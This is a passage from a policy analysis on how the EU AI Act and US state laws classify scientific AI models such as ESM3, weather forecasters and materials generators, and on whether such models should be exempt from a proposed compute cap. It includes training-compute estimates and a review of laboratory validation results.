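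Classification now has practical consequences because the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind the Court of Justice, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively.

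### ESM3 and the language criterion

The protein model ESM3 is a good test of the rule because it is broad within biology but produces no ordinary language. Its open version doesn't meet the criterion, whatever its outputs, because its training used only about a fortieth of the 10^23 FLOP threshold. The largest version used about ten times the threshold, so its status depends on its outputs.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 fails the language criterion. The model outputs strings of amino acids, three-dimensional coordinates and descriptions of function formatted for biologists' software. The Commission's reasons for singling out language, which include its use in communication and reasoning, describe human language. The Commission's treatment of music also supports the conclusion, since even a model that sings intelligible lyrics is out of scope if it can do little else. *Biological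 tools and the EU AI Act* (Moulange, Nelson and Wünn, 2025), written before the guidelines, reached a similar conclusion. Qureshi and colleagues summarise it as finding that the Act does not easily accommodate foundation models that specialise in one field.

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) interprets the criterion more broadly, since it requires a model to "generate language" but does not specify human language. ESM3 reads and writes sequences in which the arrangement of amino acids carries meaning, much as the arrangement of words does in a sentence. On this reading, the AI Office would only have to confirm that protein and DNA sequences count as language.

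The inclusion of computer code gives Hopkins some support, because code is not human language either. But a model that writes code can give instructions to almost any computer, so the Commission's reason for choosing language also applies fairly well to code. It applies less easily to proteins. Chess moves also have a written notation with strict rules and meaning, yet the Commission says that a chess model generates no text. That example would make little sense if any meaningful string of symbols were a language. The AI Office could still adopt Hopkins's reading, but this would be more a change of policy than a clarification.

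Hopkins's other route to counting a biological model as general is the correction for versatile models. ESM3 can work with a protein's sequence, structure and function, and Hopkins compares this to the communication, storage of knowledge and reasoning that the Commission values in language. Hopkins adds that biological models work well together. For example, one model can generate a viral genome and another can predict how virulent the virus would be. A narrow model might therefore count as general because of what it makes possible when combined with others.

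Under that last argument, far too many models would count as general-purpose. A weather forecast is an input to models of floods, harvests and electricity demand, but nobody calls the forecasting model general-purpose for that reason. The Act also requires that a model can be built into other products in addition to being general, so meeting that requirement can hardly be enough to establish generality.

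### Why Annex XIII does not settle the matter

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk when its compute does not settle the question. One criterion is the type of input and output, and the annex gives biological sequences as an example. Recital 110 mentions the risk that AI could lower the barriers to developing weapons, including biological ones.

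Neither passage is enough by itself to cover a protein model. Article 51 sets out when "a general-purpose AI model" counts as one with systemic risk, so the Commission can apply Annex XIII only to a model that is already general-purpose. Qureshi et al. and Hopkins agree. The annex could cover a language model that is unusually good at designing proteins, but it would not cover a dedicated protein model that is even better at it.

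Classifying ESM3 as general-purpose would also impose only the basic duties of documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act requires risk assessment and protection against misuse only for models with systemic risk. The largest ESM3 used about a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes such risk, so the Commission would have to designate it separately for those requirements to apply.

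### Whether breadth within one field is generality

The disagreement about ESM3 is over how to count tasks. Qureshi and colleagues list five for ESM3: generating new sequences, predicting structures, finding a sequence that folds into a given structure, annotating functions, and designing proteins step by step. A biologist may regard these as quite different tasks, though to someone outside the field they are all protein modelling.

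Both ways of counting are defensible, but the finer one is hard to limit to protein models. A weather model predicts temperature, wind, rainfall and storm paths, which a meteorologist also considers different jobs. If a protein model counts as general because it performs five tasks, a weather model that performs four would probably count as general too. That would remove the distinction between narrow and general models, which an exemption for science depends on.

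Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, offer a test that avoids counting jobs. They wrote it as external experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The evaluator starts by excluding any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions may be text, speech or a few worked examples. The evaluator then tests the remaining models on four broad abilities:

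- finding relevant information
- understanding and expressing ideas
- learning concepts from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Each test question has a rated difficulty for each ability. A model's score for an ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, and the evaluator combines the scores into one measure, for instance by averaging them.

ESM3 would almost certainly fail the test. A user can prompt it with part of a protein, which is arguably an instruction, but it has no obvious way to show logical reasoning in a string of amino acids. Burden and colleagues note that some outputs are too constrained to demonstrate any of the abilities. They took the abilities from research on human intelligence, and a protein model can be extremely good at biology without having them. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that a model is narrow, but it doesn't show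 whether the model is dangerous.

Burden and colleagues do not set a pass mark, but they suggest that a score of about 4 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model. Their own average scores fit that suggestion poorly, so the pass mark needs to be chosen with care.

| Model | Average score | General-purpose at a pass mark of 4? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 14-billion-parameter model | 4.13 | Yes |
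| GPT-4o | 3.90 | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | No |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No |

GPT-4o and the large Llama model are plainly general-purpose chatbots, but they fall short because the test measures how well a model performs as well as how broadly. Newer models trained to reason score higher. Burden and colleagues worry that a low pass mark would include too many weak language models. That hardly matters for an exemption from a compute cap, which only needs to separate scientific models from general ones. A pass mark well below 4 would be safer, because the cap is meant to restrict general models trained with a lot of compute, even weak ones.

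ESM3 is better classed as a narrow model in a hazardous field. Calling it general-purpose in order to regulate its biological risks would have the unwelcome effect of removing its exemption under a cap. A separate biological threshold would address those risks without removing the exemption.

### What the four remedies would change

Qureshi and colleagues propose four ways to bring ESM3 and similar models under EU rules, and they regard them as compatible with one another.

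| Remedy | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Designate ESM3 under the existing Act | ESM3 would have the full duties for systemic risk | Needs a broad reading of "generality", one model at a time |
| Revise the guidelines | Large biological models could count as general-purpose | Below 10^25 FLOP, they would have only the basic duties without a further decision |
| Amend Article 51 of the Act | The Commission could designate a risky model that is not general-purpose | Slow |
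| Use other EU laws | Export controls or biotechnology law could cover biological models | Export controls do not stop misuse inside the EU |

Designation is the quickest remedy, and Qureshi and colleagues consider it the easiest in the short term. It could cover both the open version of ESM3 and the largest version, because it does not depend on a compute threshold. However, the Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and there is no accepted way to make that comparison for a protein model. Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, surveyed 480 biological AI systems for the Joint Research Centre and reported that frameworks for assessing their potential for misuse were still being developed.

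The Commission could revise its guidelines without new legislation. Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language requirement, making an exception to it, or adding a test for broad ability within a specialised domain. If the requirement were dropped, the Commission's own weather example would meet the criterion at 10^24 FLOP, and only the correction for narrow models could exclude it. An exception limited to biological sequences would avoid that. The open version of ESM3 would not meet the main criterion under any of these changes, because its compute would still be too low.

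Amending Article 51 would address the problem most directly. The Commission could then regulate a protein model because it is hazardous, without having to argue that it is general. RFdiffusion, the protein design program, could also qualify despite its very low training compute. Qureshi and colleagues prefer designation together with revised guidelines, largely because an amendment would take a long time. Drafters of a new law or treaty don't face that delay and can define the two classes separately from the start.

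### Definitions in American laws and bills

California's SB 53 also makes generality part of the definition. A "foundation model" must be trained on "a broad data set", "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. No known biological model is near that figure, so the definition would affect biological models only if one grew that large.

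A weather model would fail at least the condition on outputs, however much compute it used. A protein model is slightly harder to classify, but it would probably be outside the law too. Its training data could include proteins from every branch of life, which is broad by a biologist's standards, and users can adapt it to many tasks in biology. But a model must meet all three conditions, and one that outputs only proteins is hard to describe as designed for generality of output. SB 53 has the same mismatch as the AI Act, because the catastrophic risks it addresses include help with biological weapons.

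The statute doesn't define "broad" or "generality", and it gives no worked examples like the Commission's, which leaves more room for argument. For instance, a developer of a large language model for chemistry could claim that its data set was not broad, even though the model could write essays and computer code.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, along with some models distilled from them. It did not require a model to have broad training data or general outputs, so it would have covered a sufficiently large weather model. New York later rewrote the act to follow California's approach, so it should no longer cover such a model.

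The next table applies the approaches to imaginary models trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Each would cost around $200 million to train, based on the MIRI team's estimate of about $1 million per 10^24 operations.

| Model | EU criterion for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's bill of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Weather model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
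| Protein model | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Language model specialised in chemistry | Covered, unless it proves narrow | Probably covered | Covered |

The same reading applies to Illinois's SB 315 and to the three proposals in Congress in late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. A definition that requires broad data or general outputs excludes a weather model of any size, and probably a protein model too. A definition based only on compute or cost includes both once they are large enough. If a bill lets an agency write or change the definition, which models are covered can change without a new vote.

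### A scientific model with a language interface

Scientists increasingly want to use specialised models by typing a request in ordinary language. The easiest arrangement to classify is one in which a chatbot interprets the request, runs a separate protein model and explains the result. The chatbot is general-purpose and the protein model is not, and connecting them doesn't change what either can generate alone.

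The combination may still be more dangerous than its parts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes how AI agents may coordinate several biological tools throughout a project, from scientific reasoning and planning to laboratory automation. It warns that this could give more people access to biological capabilities. Classifying models individually cannot address that risk. The developer of the general-purpose agent is better placed to address it by testing the agent with the tools its users are likely to connect.

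A single network that produces both scientific results and text is harder to classify. Suppose a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP also writes a short bulletin about each forecast. It generates text, so it meets the Commission's criterion, but it might be as narrow as a speech transcriber. Its breadth depends largely on how it gained the ability to write. If the developer trained the text part from scratch on old bulletins, it can probably write only bulletins. If the developer attached a ready-made language model, the network may be able to do everything that model could, including tasks unrelated to weather.

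Under the instruction test from Burden and colleagues, a model that writes a bulletin for every forecast but cannot respond to any other request is still narrow. Testers should also try modest retraining, since the network may have a general ability that the released product doesn't expose.

A developer could evade a cap by training a large language model, releasing it only inside a program that displays numerical forecasts, and applying for an exemption on the ground that its product generates no text. The test therefore has to apply to everything the trained network can generate with any filters and restrictions removed. Burden and colleagues mention that cryptographic methods might one day confine a general model to a particular device or application. That could justify lighter duties for using the model, but not an exemption for training it, because the company would still possess a general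 model.

### A language model that writes proteins

Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, so an ordinary language model can learn to produce proteins without changes to its design. Its output file would look the same as ESM3's. An output test therefore cannot rely on the format and has to cover what else the model can write.

The Commission's rule works well in the simplest case. Galactica, the science model that probably fell outside the US order's test for "primarily" biological data, meets the EU criterion because it generates text and was trained with about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The share of its training data that was biological doesn't affect the result.

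The Commission considers a model to be the same model from the start of its main training run through any later fine-tuning by the original developer. A company therefore cannot take a general language model out of scope just by training it on proteins at the end and renaming it. It would have to show that the resulting model could no longer perform a wide range of tasks.

When a company specialises another company's model, the European Commission's guidance gives it a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it has to document only its own changes. Carbon-X, the DNA model built on Qwen3-14B, shows how high that threshold is. Its later training used 300 billion tokens on a network of the same size, so it would exceed a third only if Qwen3-14B had been trained on fewer than 900 billion tokens, which would be very few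 for a modern language model. The Commission set the threshold high to protect ordinary fine-tuning, but it is much too high for biological risk because a little retraining can undo the exclusion of sensitive data.

Specialisation can also weaken a language model's other skills, and at some point it might be fair to call it a protein model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied when a modified model should count as a new one. An evaluator could compare the two versions' abilities or individual answers, or use indirect measures such as the compute and data used for the change. They found it difficult to set a threshold for either method and called for experiments on how well the indirect measures predict changes in behaviour.

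An exemption from a cap should not depend on that threshold. A model that has lost its general skills may recover them after a little retraining, and its developer must first have trained or obtained a general model. It is safer to treat any model built from a general-purpose model as general-purpose and count the original training towards the cap. A laboratory that wants the exemption can train a protein model from scratch, as the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 did.

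## Testing the exemption on weather and climate models

Weather and climate models are the strongest candidates for an exemption from a compute cap. They output maps of temperature, wind and rain, and it is hard to see how one could escape human control or help anyone cause mass harm. But most are too small to need an exemption. The best-known forecasting models probably took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below even the tier where the MIRI draft requires approval. The exceptions are models that public laboratories train on supercomputers, and at least one planned run would exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

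### How a learned forecaster works

A conventional forecast is a physics simulation. A supercomputer starts from an estimate of the current weather and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. More computing power allows a finer grid and a more accurate forecast, but the simulation does not learn from past weather. To improve it, experts have to refine the equations or the methods for solving them.

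A learned forecaster finds patterns in past weather instead. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example from Google DeepMind. The model takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and outputs the state six hours ahead. Each state covers the globe with about a million grid points, roughly 28 km apart at the equator. Every point has 227 values, such as temperature, humidity and wind speed at different heights. Running the model 40 times, with each output fed back in as input, gives a ten-day forecast.

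Training adjusted the network's 36.7 million parameters to reduce its error in predicting states from a 39-year archive called ERA5. The network was not given the equations. ERA5 comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose own forecasts are the usual standard of comparison. ERA5 combines past observations with a physics simulation, so learned forecasters still depend on conventional models for their training data.

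GraphCast gives a single forecast, while its successor GenCast gives an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible next state of the weather, so different noise leads to a different forecast.

### Training compute of the models in use

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, used GraphCast's public code to count its operations. One prediction takes 2.97 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on one example costs about three times as much, as it does for a language model. In the main training stage, GraphCast processed 300,000 batches of 32 examples:

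3 × (2.97 × 10^13) × 32 × 300,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP

In a second stage, the network practised forecasting several steps ahead, first two and eventually twelve, with 1,000 batches at each length. Since 2 + 3 + ... + 12 = 77, this was equivalent to 77,000 single-step batches:

3 × (2.97 × 10^13) × 32 × 77,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The total is about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, a ninth of the MIRI draft's approval threshold.

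An estimate from chip time gives a very different answer. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips for about four weeks. The chip's peak speed is 275 trillion FLOP/s, so at the 50 percent utilisation in the European Commission's examples:

32 × (28 × 86,400) × (2.75 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The chip-time estimate is ten times the direct count and just over the approval threshold. The direct count is more reliable, because GraphCast spends much of its time moving data between memory and processor instead of calculating. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured five weather models on Nvidia's H100 chip and found that GraphCast reached only 1 percent of the advertised peak speed, compared with 37 percent for Microsoft's Aurora. A regulator who accepts chip-time estimates for scientific models should therefore require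 a measured utilisation rate. The language-model formula, 6 × P × D, is even less suitable, because it underestimates GraphCast's training compute by a factor of about 400,000 if each weather state counts as one token.

Microsoft's Aurora is larger, with 1.3 billion parameters, and also predicts air pollution. Its main training stage took about two and a half weeks on 32 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024). Subramanian and colleagues trained a similar type of network on A100s at about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, Aurora's main stage would have used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. ECMWF's own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), took about a week to train on 64 A100s, according to *AIFS* (2024). The same speed would give 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but the true figure is probably lower, since Yu and colleagues found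 that AIFS reached less than 2 percent of the H100's peak speed.

GenCast's training compute is harder to estimate. The model used the same training archive and grid as GraphCast. The small version of AERIS, a diffusion model of similar skill, took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so GenCast probably took less than 10^23 FLOP and may or may not have exceeded 10^22.

### The supercomputer models

Papers about the largest weather models often report training speeds from short tests, which does not mean that anyone finished training the models. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of diffusion models from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The team ran the 40-billion-parameter version at 1.02 × 10^19 FLOP/s on the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer, which is unrelated to Microsoft's model of the same name. They estimate that training at that speed would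 take about 15 hours, or 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. However, their forecasting results come from a 1.3-billion-parameter version. Scaling the estimate by parameter count gives about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for that version.

The team was also working towards a fully trained version with 13 billion parameters. It expected training to take around 1.5 million node-hours (a node is one of a supercomputer's component computers), or about a week on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. At the speed the team measured for this version, that comes to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

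ORBIT-2, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, sharpens coarse climate data into detailed local maps instead of forecasting. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports running a 10-billion-parameter version at 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 32,768 GPUs. At that speed, a run would pass 10^23 FLOP after 15 hours, 10^24 after six and a half days and 10^25 after about two months. *ORBIT* (2024) reports that the model's predecessor, which had 113 billion parameters, ran at 6.84 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so it would have needed 17 days to reach 10^24.

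*4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues, 2026) presented BEAST, one of the newest large models, in September. Each of BEAST's parameters is a range of likely values instead of a single number, so the model can estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. The team trained a version with 700 million parameters on the German supercomputer JUPITER. Training took about 11 passes through 40 years of data, each lasting 25.45 hours at 7.05 × 10^16 FLOP/s, for a total of about 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

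| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold exceeded | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 1.1 × 10^21 | None | No approval needed |
| AIFS | at most about 5 × 10^21 | None | No approval needed |
| Microsoft's Aurora, main stage | about 6 × 10^21 | None | No approval needed |
| AERIS, 1.3 billion parameters | about 2 × 10^22 | 10^22 | Approval needed |
| BEAST, 700 million | about 7 × 10^22 | 10^22 | Approval needed |
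| AERIS, 40 billion, if trained for 15 hours | 5.5 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Approval needed |
| AERIS, 13 billion, as planned | about 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Banned |

None of these models exceeds 10^25. The figures are rough. All except those for GraphCast and the planned AERIS run are within about a factor of two of a threshold, so an error of that size could move a model across it. The MIRI draft's conversion to 16-bit arithmetic would also raise BEAST's total, because parts of the training used 32-bit numbers, but the total would have to rise fourteenfold to reach the cap.

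### Forecast scores and daily use

Small models already forecast very well. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with ECMWF's most accurate single forecast on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and lead time, and GraphCast had the smaller error on 90 percent of them. Some of that advantage could have come from blurring, since a smooth map that averages possible outcomes tends to score better than a sharp map with a storm in the wrong place. When the researchers blurred each set of forecasts by the amount that most reduced its error, GraphCast still did better on 88 percent of the combinations.

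In *GenCast* (2023), Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues made the harder comparison with ECMWF's ensemble. GenCast was better on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets and produced each 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip. That test used weather from 2019 and started GenCast from ERA5 data, which a forecaster does not have in real time. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports a more realistic test, comparing Google DeepMind's next model, FGN, with GenCast under the operational conditions of daily forecasting.

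ECMWF has run AIFS, its AI forecasting system, operationally since February 2025 and a 51-member ensemble version since July 2025. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for renewable energy in the Alps, calls AIFS the first fully operational global AI model and puts its energy use at about a thousandth of a conventional system's. European forecasting still relies mainly on the conventional system. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes newer versions that predict the ocean surface along with the atmosphere.

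Less evidence supports the supercomputer models. The small AERIS model matched or beat ECMWF's ensemble and was competitive with GenCast, though its forecasts were overconfident. It also produced realistic weather patterns for up to 90 days, much longer than GenCast can run before becoming unstable. BEAST did at least as well as FGN on four variables at 12 and 24 hours ahead, and it estimated uncertainty more accurately. Kieckhefen and colleagues also report good results for a cyclone, a heat wave and a cold spell, but three events are too few to establish skill at predicting extremes.

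### Whether larger models forecast better

An exemption from a cap is useful only if models above the cap would forecast better than those below it. Among small models, the larger ones forecast better. Yu and colleagues trained five types of forecaster and found that accuracy improved in a regular way with more parameters and training. For Microsoft's Aurora, ten times as much training data cut the error measure by a factor of up to 3.2. With a fixed compute budget, longer training generally helped more than a larger network.

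These experiments stopped before the models had trained on the whole archive once, but Subramanian and colleagues trained theirs well past that point. Their models improved predictably up to 6 × 10^19 FLOP, but fell short of the trend at 3 × 10^20 and 2.25 × 10^21. The two largest runs went through the data about 6 and 14 times, and the researchers think the networks had begun to memorise it. ERA5 has only about 330,000 hourly snapshots for the years they used, and it is impossible to go back and collect more observations.

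Limited data may not be the whole explanation. The ocean version of AIFS left out the 14 years before 1993 because the ocean archive starts that year, and this had a negligible effect on its forecasts. Older records may be less useful, or AIFS may be too small to benefit from them.

Better methods have also reduced the compute needed to train weather models. Subramanian and colleagues' most efficient model matched GraphCast with 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a tenth of GraphCast's compute. Its main training took about six hours on 32 chips.

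None of these models has a published forecasting result from a run above 10^23 FLOP, so the case for training at that scale relies on expected gains. Wang and colleagues found that increasing ORBIT-2 from 9.5 million to 126 million parameters reduced its typical temperature error from 3.8 to 0.5 degrees, but they gave no accuracy scores for the 10-billion-parameter version.

There are still good reasons to expect some benefit from extra compute. Subramanian and colleagues studied models that give a single forecast, and warn that ensemble models may scale differently. BEAST used much of its compute to estimate uncertainty, running 96 random variants of the network at every training step. More compute may therefore improve a model's uncertainty estimates even after its single best forecast has stopped improving.

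Finer maps could also raise training compute. A global grid with points 1 km apart has almost 800 times as many points as one at 28 km. If training compute rises in proportion, the efficient model from Subramanian and colleagues would need about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, GraphCast about 8 × 10^23 and BEAST more than 5 × 10^25. Developers can avoid much of this increase. *AirCast-SR* (2026) presents a model that learns from small patches of the map to refine GraphCast's forecasts to 1 km for the United States. Its developers expect more compute and more years of data to help it eventually overtake conventional systems.

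### The case for an exemption

Inspectors can check that these models have narrow outputs. A forecasting model cannot accept an instruction or write a sentence, and under the Commission's guidelines a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP already falls outside the rules for general-purpose models. Even the broader systems, which cover air pollution or the ocean, only predict physical quantities at points on a map.

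Inspectors can also check the training data of weather and climate models more easily than in most other fields. GraphCast, GenCast, AERIS and BEAST were all trained on ERA5, a public archive of known size. An inspector could compare a developer's files with the original and would quickly notice several terabytes of added text or video.

The public benefit of these models is large. Price and colleagues give the example of a city deciding whether to prepare for extreme heat the next day, when preparation costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent. By a standard measure of a forecast's economic value, GenCast was worth 1.9 times as much as ECMWF's ensemble. Better forecasts of cyclone tracks also save lives. But today's models are small enough to be legal under every cap under discussion, so an exemption would add only the further benefit that larger models provide.

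There is little risk of misuse to weigh against this. Detailed wind forecasts could help an attacker predict where a toxic gas would drift, but they would help emergency services in the same way, and conventional forecasts already provide such information.

### The case against

The military value of weather forecasts is a weak reason to refuse an exemption. Armed forces plan flights and naval operations around the weather, and in June 1944 the Allied commanders postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of the forecast. A country with much better forecasts than its enemy would have an advantage, but that advantage is hard to keep when good forecasts are public. ECMWF already gives away AIFS forecasts, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) announced plans to release the model's weights under an open-source licence. A compute cap is also a poor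 way to limit military forecasting, since armed forces can use small models and physics simulations. Governments worried about secret military models could make publishing the forecasts a condition of the exemption.

A more serious objection is that weather models share their designs with general AI. GenCast uses the same diffusion method as many image and video generators, and AERIS borrows components from Meta's Llama 3 language models. Weather models also resemble world models, which developers can use to train robots or other agents. Both are networks that learn to predict the next state of an environment from its current state.

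The resemblance does not make a weather model dangerous, because a network trained only on atmospheric data has no information about streets or people. But it does make some wordings of an exemption too broad. An exemption for "models that simulate the physical world" would cover a video model trained on footage of city traffic. Limiting the exemption to listed measurements of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land would exclude that model.

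Shared designs also allow methods to spread between fields. Hatanpää and colleagues describe their technique for dividing a network among thousands of chips as broadly applicable to networks of the same type in any field. Exempt weather research could therefore make prohibited training more efficient. That risk is modest, since these papers mostly describe borrowing in the other direction, from language and image models to weather models. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques would address it better than a ban on large weather models would.

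The strongest objection to the exemption is that operators could switch computers from a large exempt training run to a prohibited one. At the speed AERIS reached, the Argonne machine could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI cap, in 27 hours and 10^25 in just over 11 days. Refusing the exemption would not remove this danger, because such machines would still exist to run physics simulations. But it would make any very large AI training run on them suspicious, whereas with an exemption inspectors would have to find out what the machine was training.

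Inspectors could not rely on who owns the machine, either. ECMWF trained its updated AIFS partly on shared European supercomputers in Italy and Spain, which many kinds of researchers use. An exemption should therefore apply to a particular training run, not to an institution or a building. The wording of the exemption should settle how closely inspectors need to watch the hardware, but a weather exemption without any monitoring would be worse than no exemption.

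### The verdict at each level

At a cap of 10^26 or 10^27, weather models need no exemption. The planned AERIS run would use 4% of the lower cap. An exemption could create a loophole, and it would not allow any additional model that anyone is known to want to train.

With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, weather and climate models do not yet need an exemption, but the law should let the regulator grant one later. If the 40-billion-parameter AERIS needed as much training data as the planned 13-billion-parameter version, training it would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the cap. A developer who wants to exceed the cap could reasonably be required to show, with results from smaller models, that forecasts are still improving with scale.

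A cap of 10^24 would ban research that a public laboratory has already planned, so an exemption is justified. Raising the limit to 10^25 for models trained only on Earth-system data would allow the planned run, and the evidence for gains from scale is too weak to justify a higher limit. Kieckhefen and colleagues note that FGN combines several networks that its developers trained separately. A cap on individual runs would not add together the compute used for each network, so developers could also use this method to stay below the cap.

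The approval tier between 10^22 and 10^24 would cause the most trouble, because it covers the small AERIS and BEAST. Weather centres also retrain their models as new data arrives, and a successor to AIFS could easily exceed 10^22. If inspectors from two governments had to approve every run, either government could delay improvements to a public forecasting service. Weather models should therefore have the MIRI draft's presumption of approval from the start. The developer would still declare the run and submit its code and data, but training could begin after a fixed period unless an inspector objected.

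These conclusions will change if the cap falls. A limit that started at 10^24 and fell by a factor of three each year, to match estimated algorithmic progress in language models, would reach 10^23 in about two years. BEAST would then be just below the limit, and a somewhat larger ensemble model would be illegal. The law should therefore set the limit for weather models as a fixed number rather than a multiple of the general cap.

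## Testing the exemption on chemistry and materials models

Chemistry and materials models are the hardest case for an exemption that covers all of science, because some of them predict which molecules are poisonous, and people can use those predictions to find poisons as well as to avoid them. In other respects they resemble weather models. They have narrow outputs and useful purposes, and they are unlikely to escape human control.

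Most of these models are either generators, which propose new molecules or crystals, or learned force fields, which predict the forces between atoms in a given structure so that chemists can simulate how it behaves.

### Proposing new crystals

A proposed crystal is of little use if it would break down into other compounds. Chemists check for this with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates a structure's energy using quantum mechanics. If no combination of known compounds made from the same elements has a lower energy, the crystal counts as stable, even if nobody has made it.

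Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures by diffusion, the method GenCast uses for weather. As Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) explain in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, MatterGen starts from a random arrangement of atoms and gradually adjusts the elements, their positions and the shape of the repeating cell. Microsoft trained it on 607,683 stable structures of up to 20 atoms each. In a sample of 1,024 generated structures, 75 percent were within the usual margin of stability according to DFT calculations. Users can steer the model towards a property by training it further on labelled examples, and 5,000 were enough for stiffness.

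Google DeepMind's GNoME, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), used conventional software to produce more than a billion candidate crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones. Neural networks estimated the energy of each candidate, DFT calculations checked the promising ones, and the results became training data for the next round. The share of selected structures that passed the check rose from less than 6 percent in the first round to more than 80 percent after six rounds. The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many were not stable when compared with the other new structures, which left 381,000 new crystals on the final list.

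Generators have since become more common. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from screening large sets of candidates to generating structures directly. Researchers outside Microsoft already use MatterGen. For example, *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) applies it to oxides of hafnium and zirconium for computer chips.

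### From proposal to laboratory

Laboratories have confirmed only a tiny share of these proposals. Merchant and colleagues matched 736 of GNoME's structures, about 0.2 percent of the final list, to crystals that other researchers had made independently. Most of the rest have not been tested.

Zeni and colleagues tested MatterGen more directly. They chose four target values for bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression, and generated 8,192 candidates for each. Filters for novelty and stability reduced the 32,768 candidates to 75. The team tried to make four and succeeded with one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. They report that its bulk modulus was within 20 percent of the 200-gigapascal target. That claim uses the highest of four measurements, 169 gigapascals, which they consider the best estimate because the powder sample probably contained gaps. The average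 was 158 gigapascals, 21 percent below the target.

That one success may not have been a new material. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed the team's X-ray data and identified the sample as a slight variation on a compound first reported in 1971. The known compound was in MatterGen's training data. MatterGen had proposed an orderly arrangement of tantalum and chromium, but in the real material the two metals share positions at random, and the novelty check missed the match. The exact proportions MatterGen proposed had never been reported, so the dispute is partly about how different a mixture must be to count as new. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published proposals, apart from some likely cases among the iron-based oxides.

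A similar dispute followed the first results from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed with Google DeepMind researchers. According to Chemistry World, the team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, and a later critique concluded that none was new. The *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. It also clarified that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

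| Project | Proposals | Laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 381,000 crystals on the final list | 736 matched crystals that others had made |
| MatterGen's stiffness test | 32,768 candidates, cut to 75 | 4 attempted, 1 made, novelty disputed |
| A-Lab | 58 target compounds | 36 successes upheld, 4 inconclusive |

These disputes weaken the argument for exempting materials models because of their large public benefits. They are less reassuring about misuse, since a poison that a model identifies is dangerous even if it was already known.

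### Predicting how atoms behave

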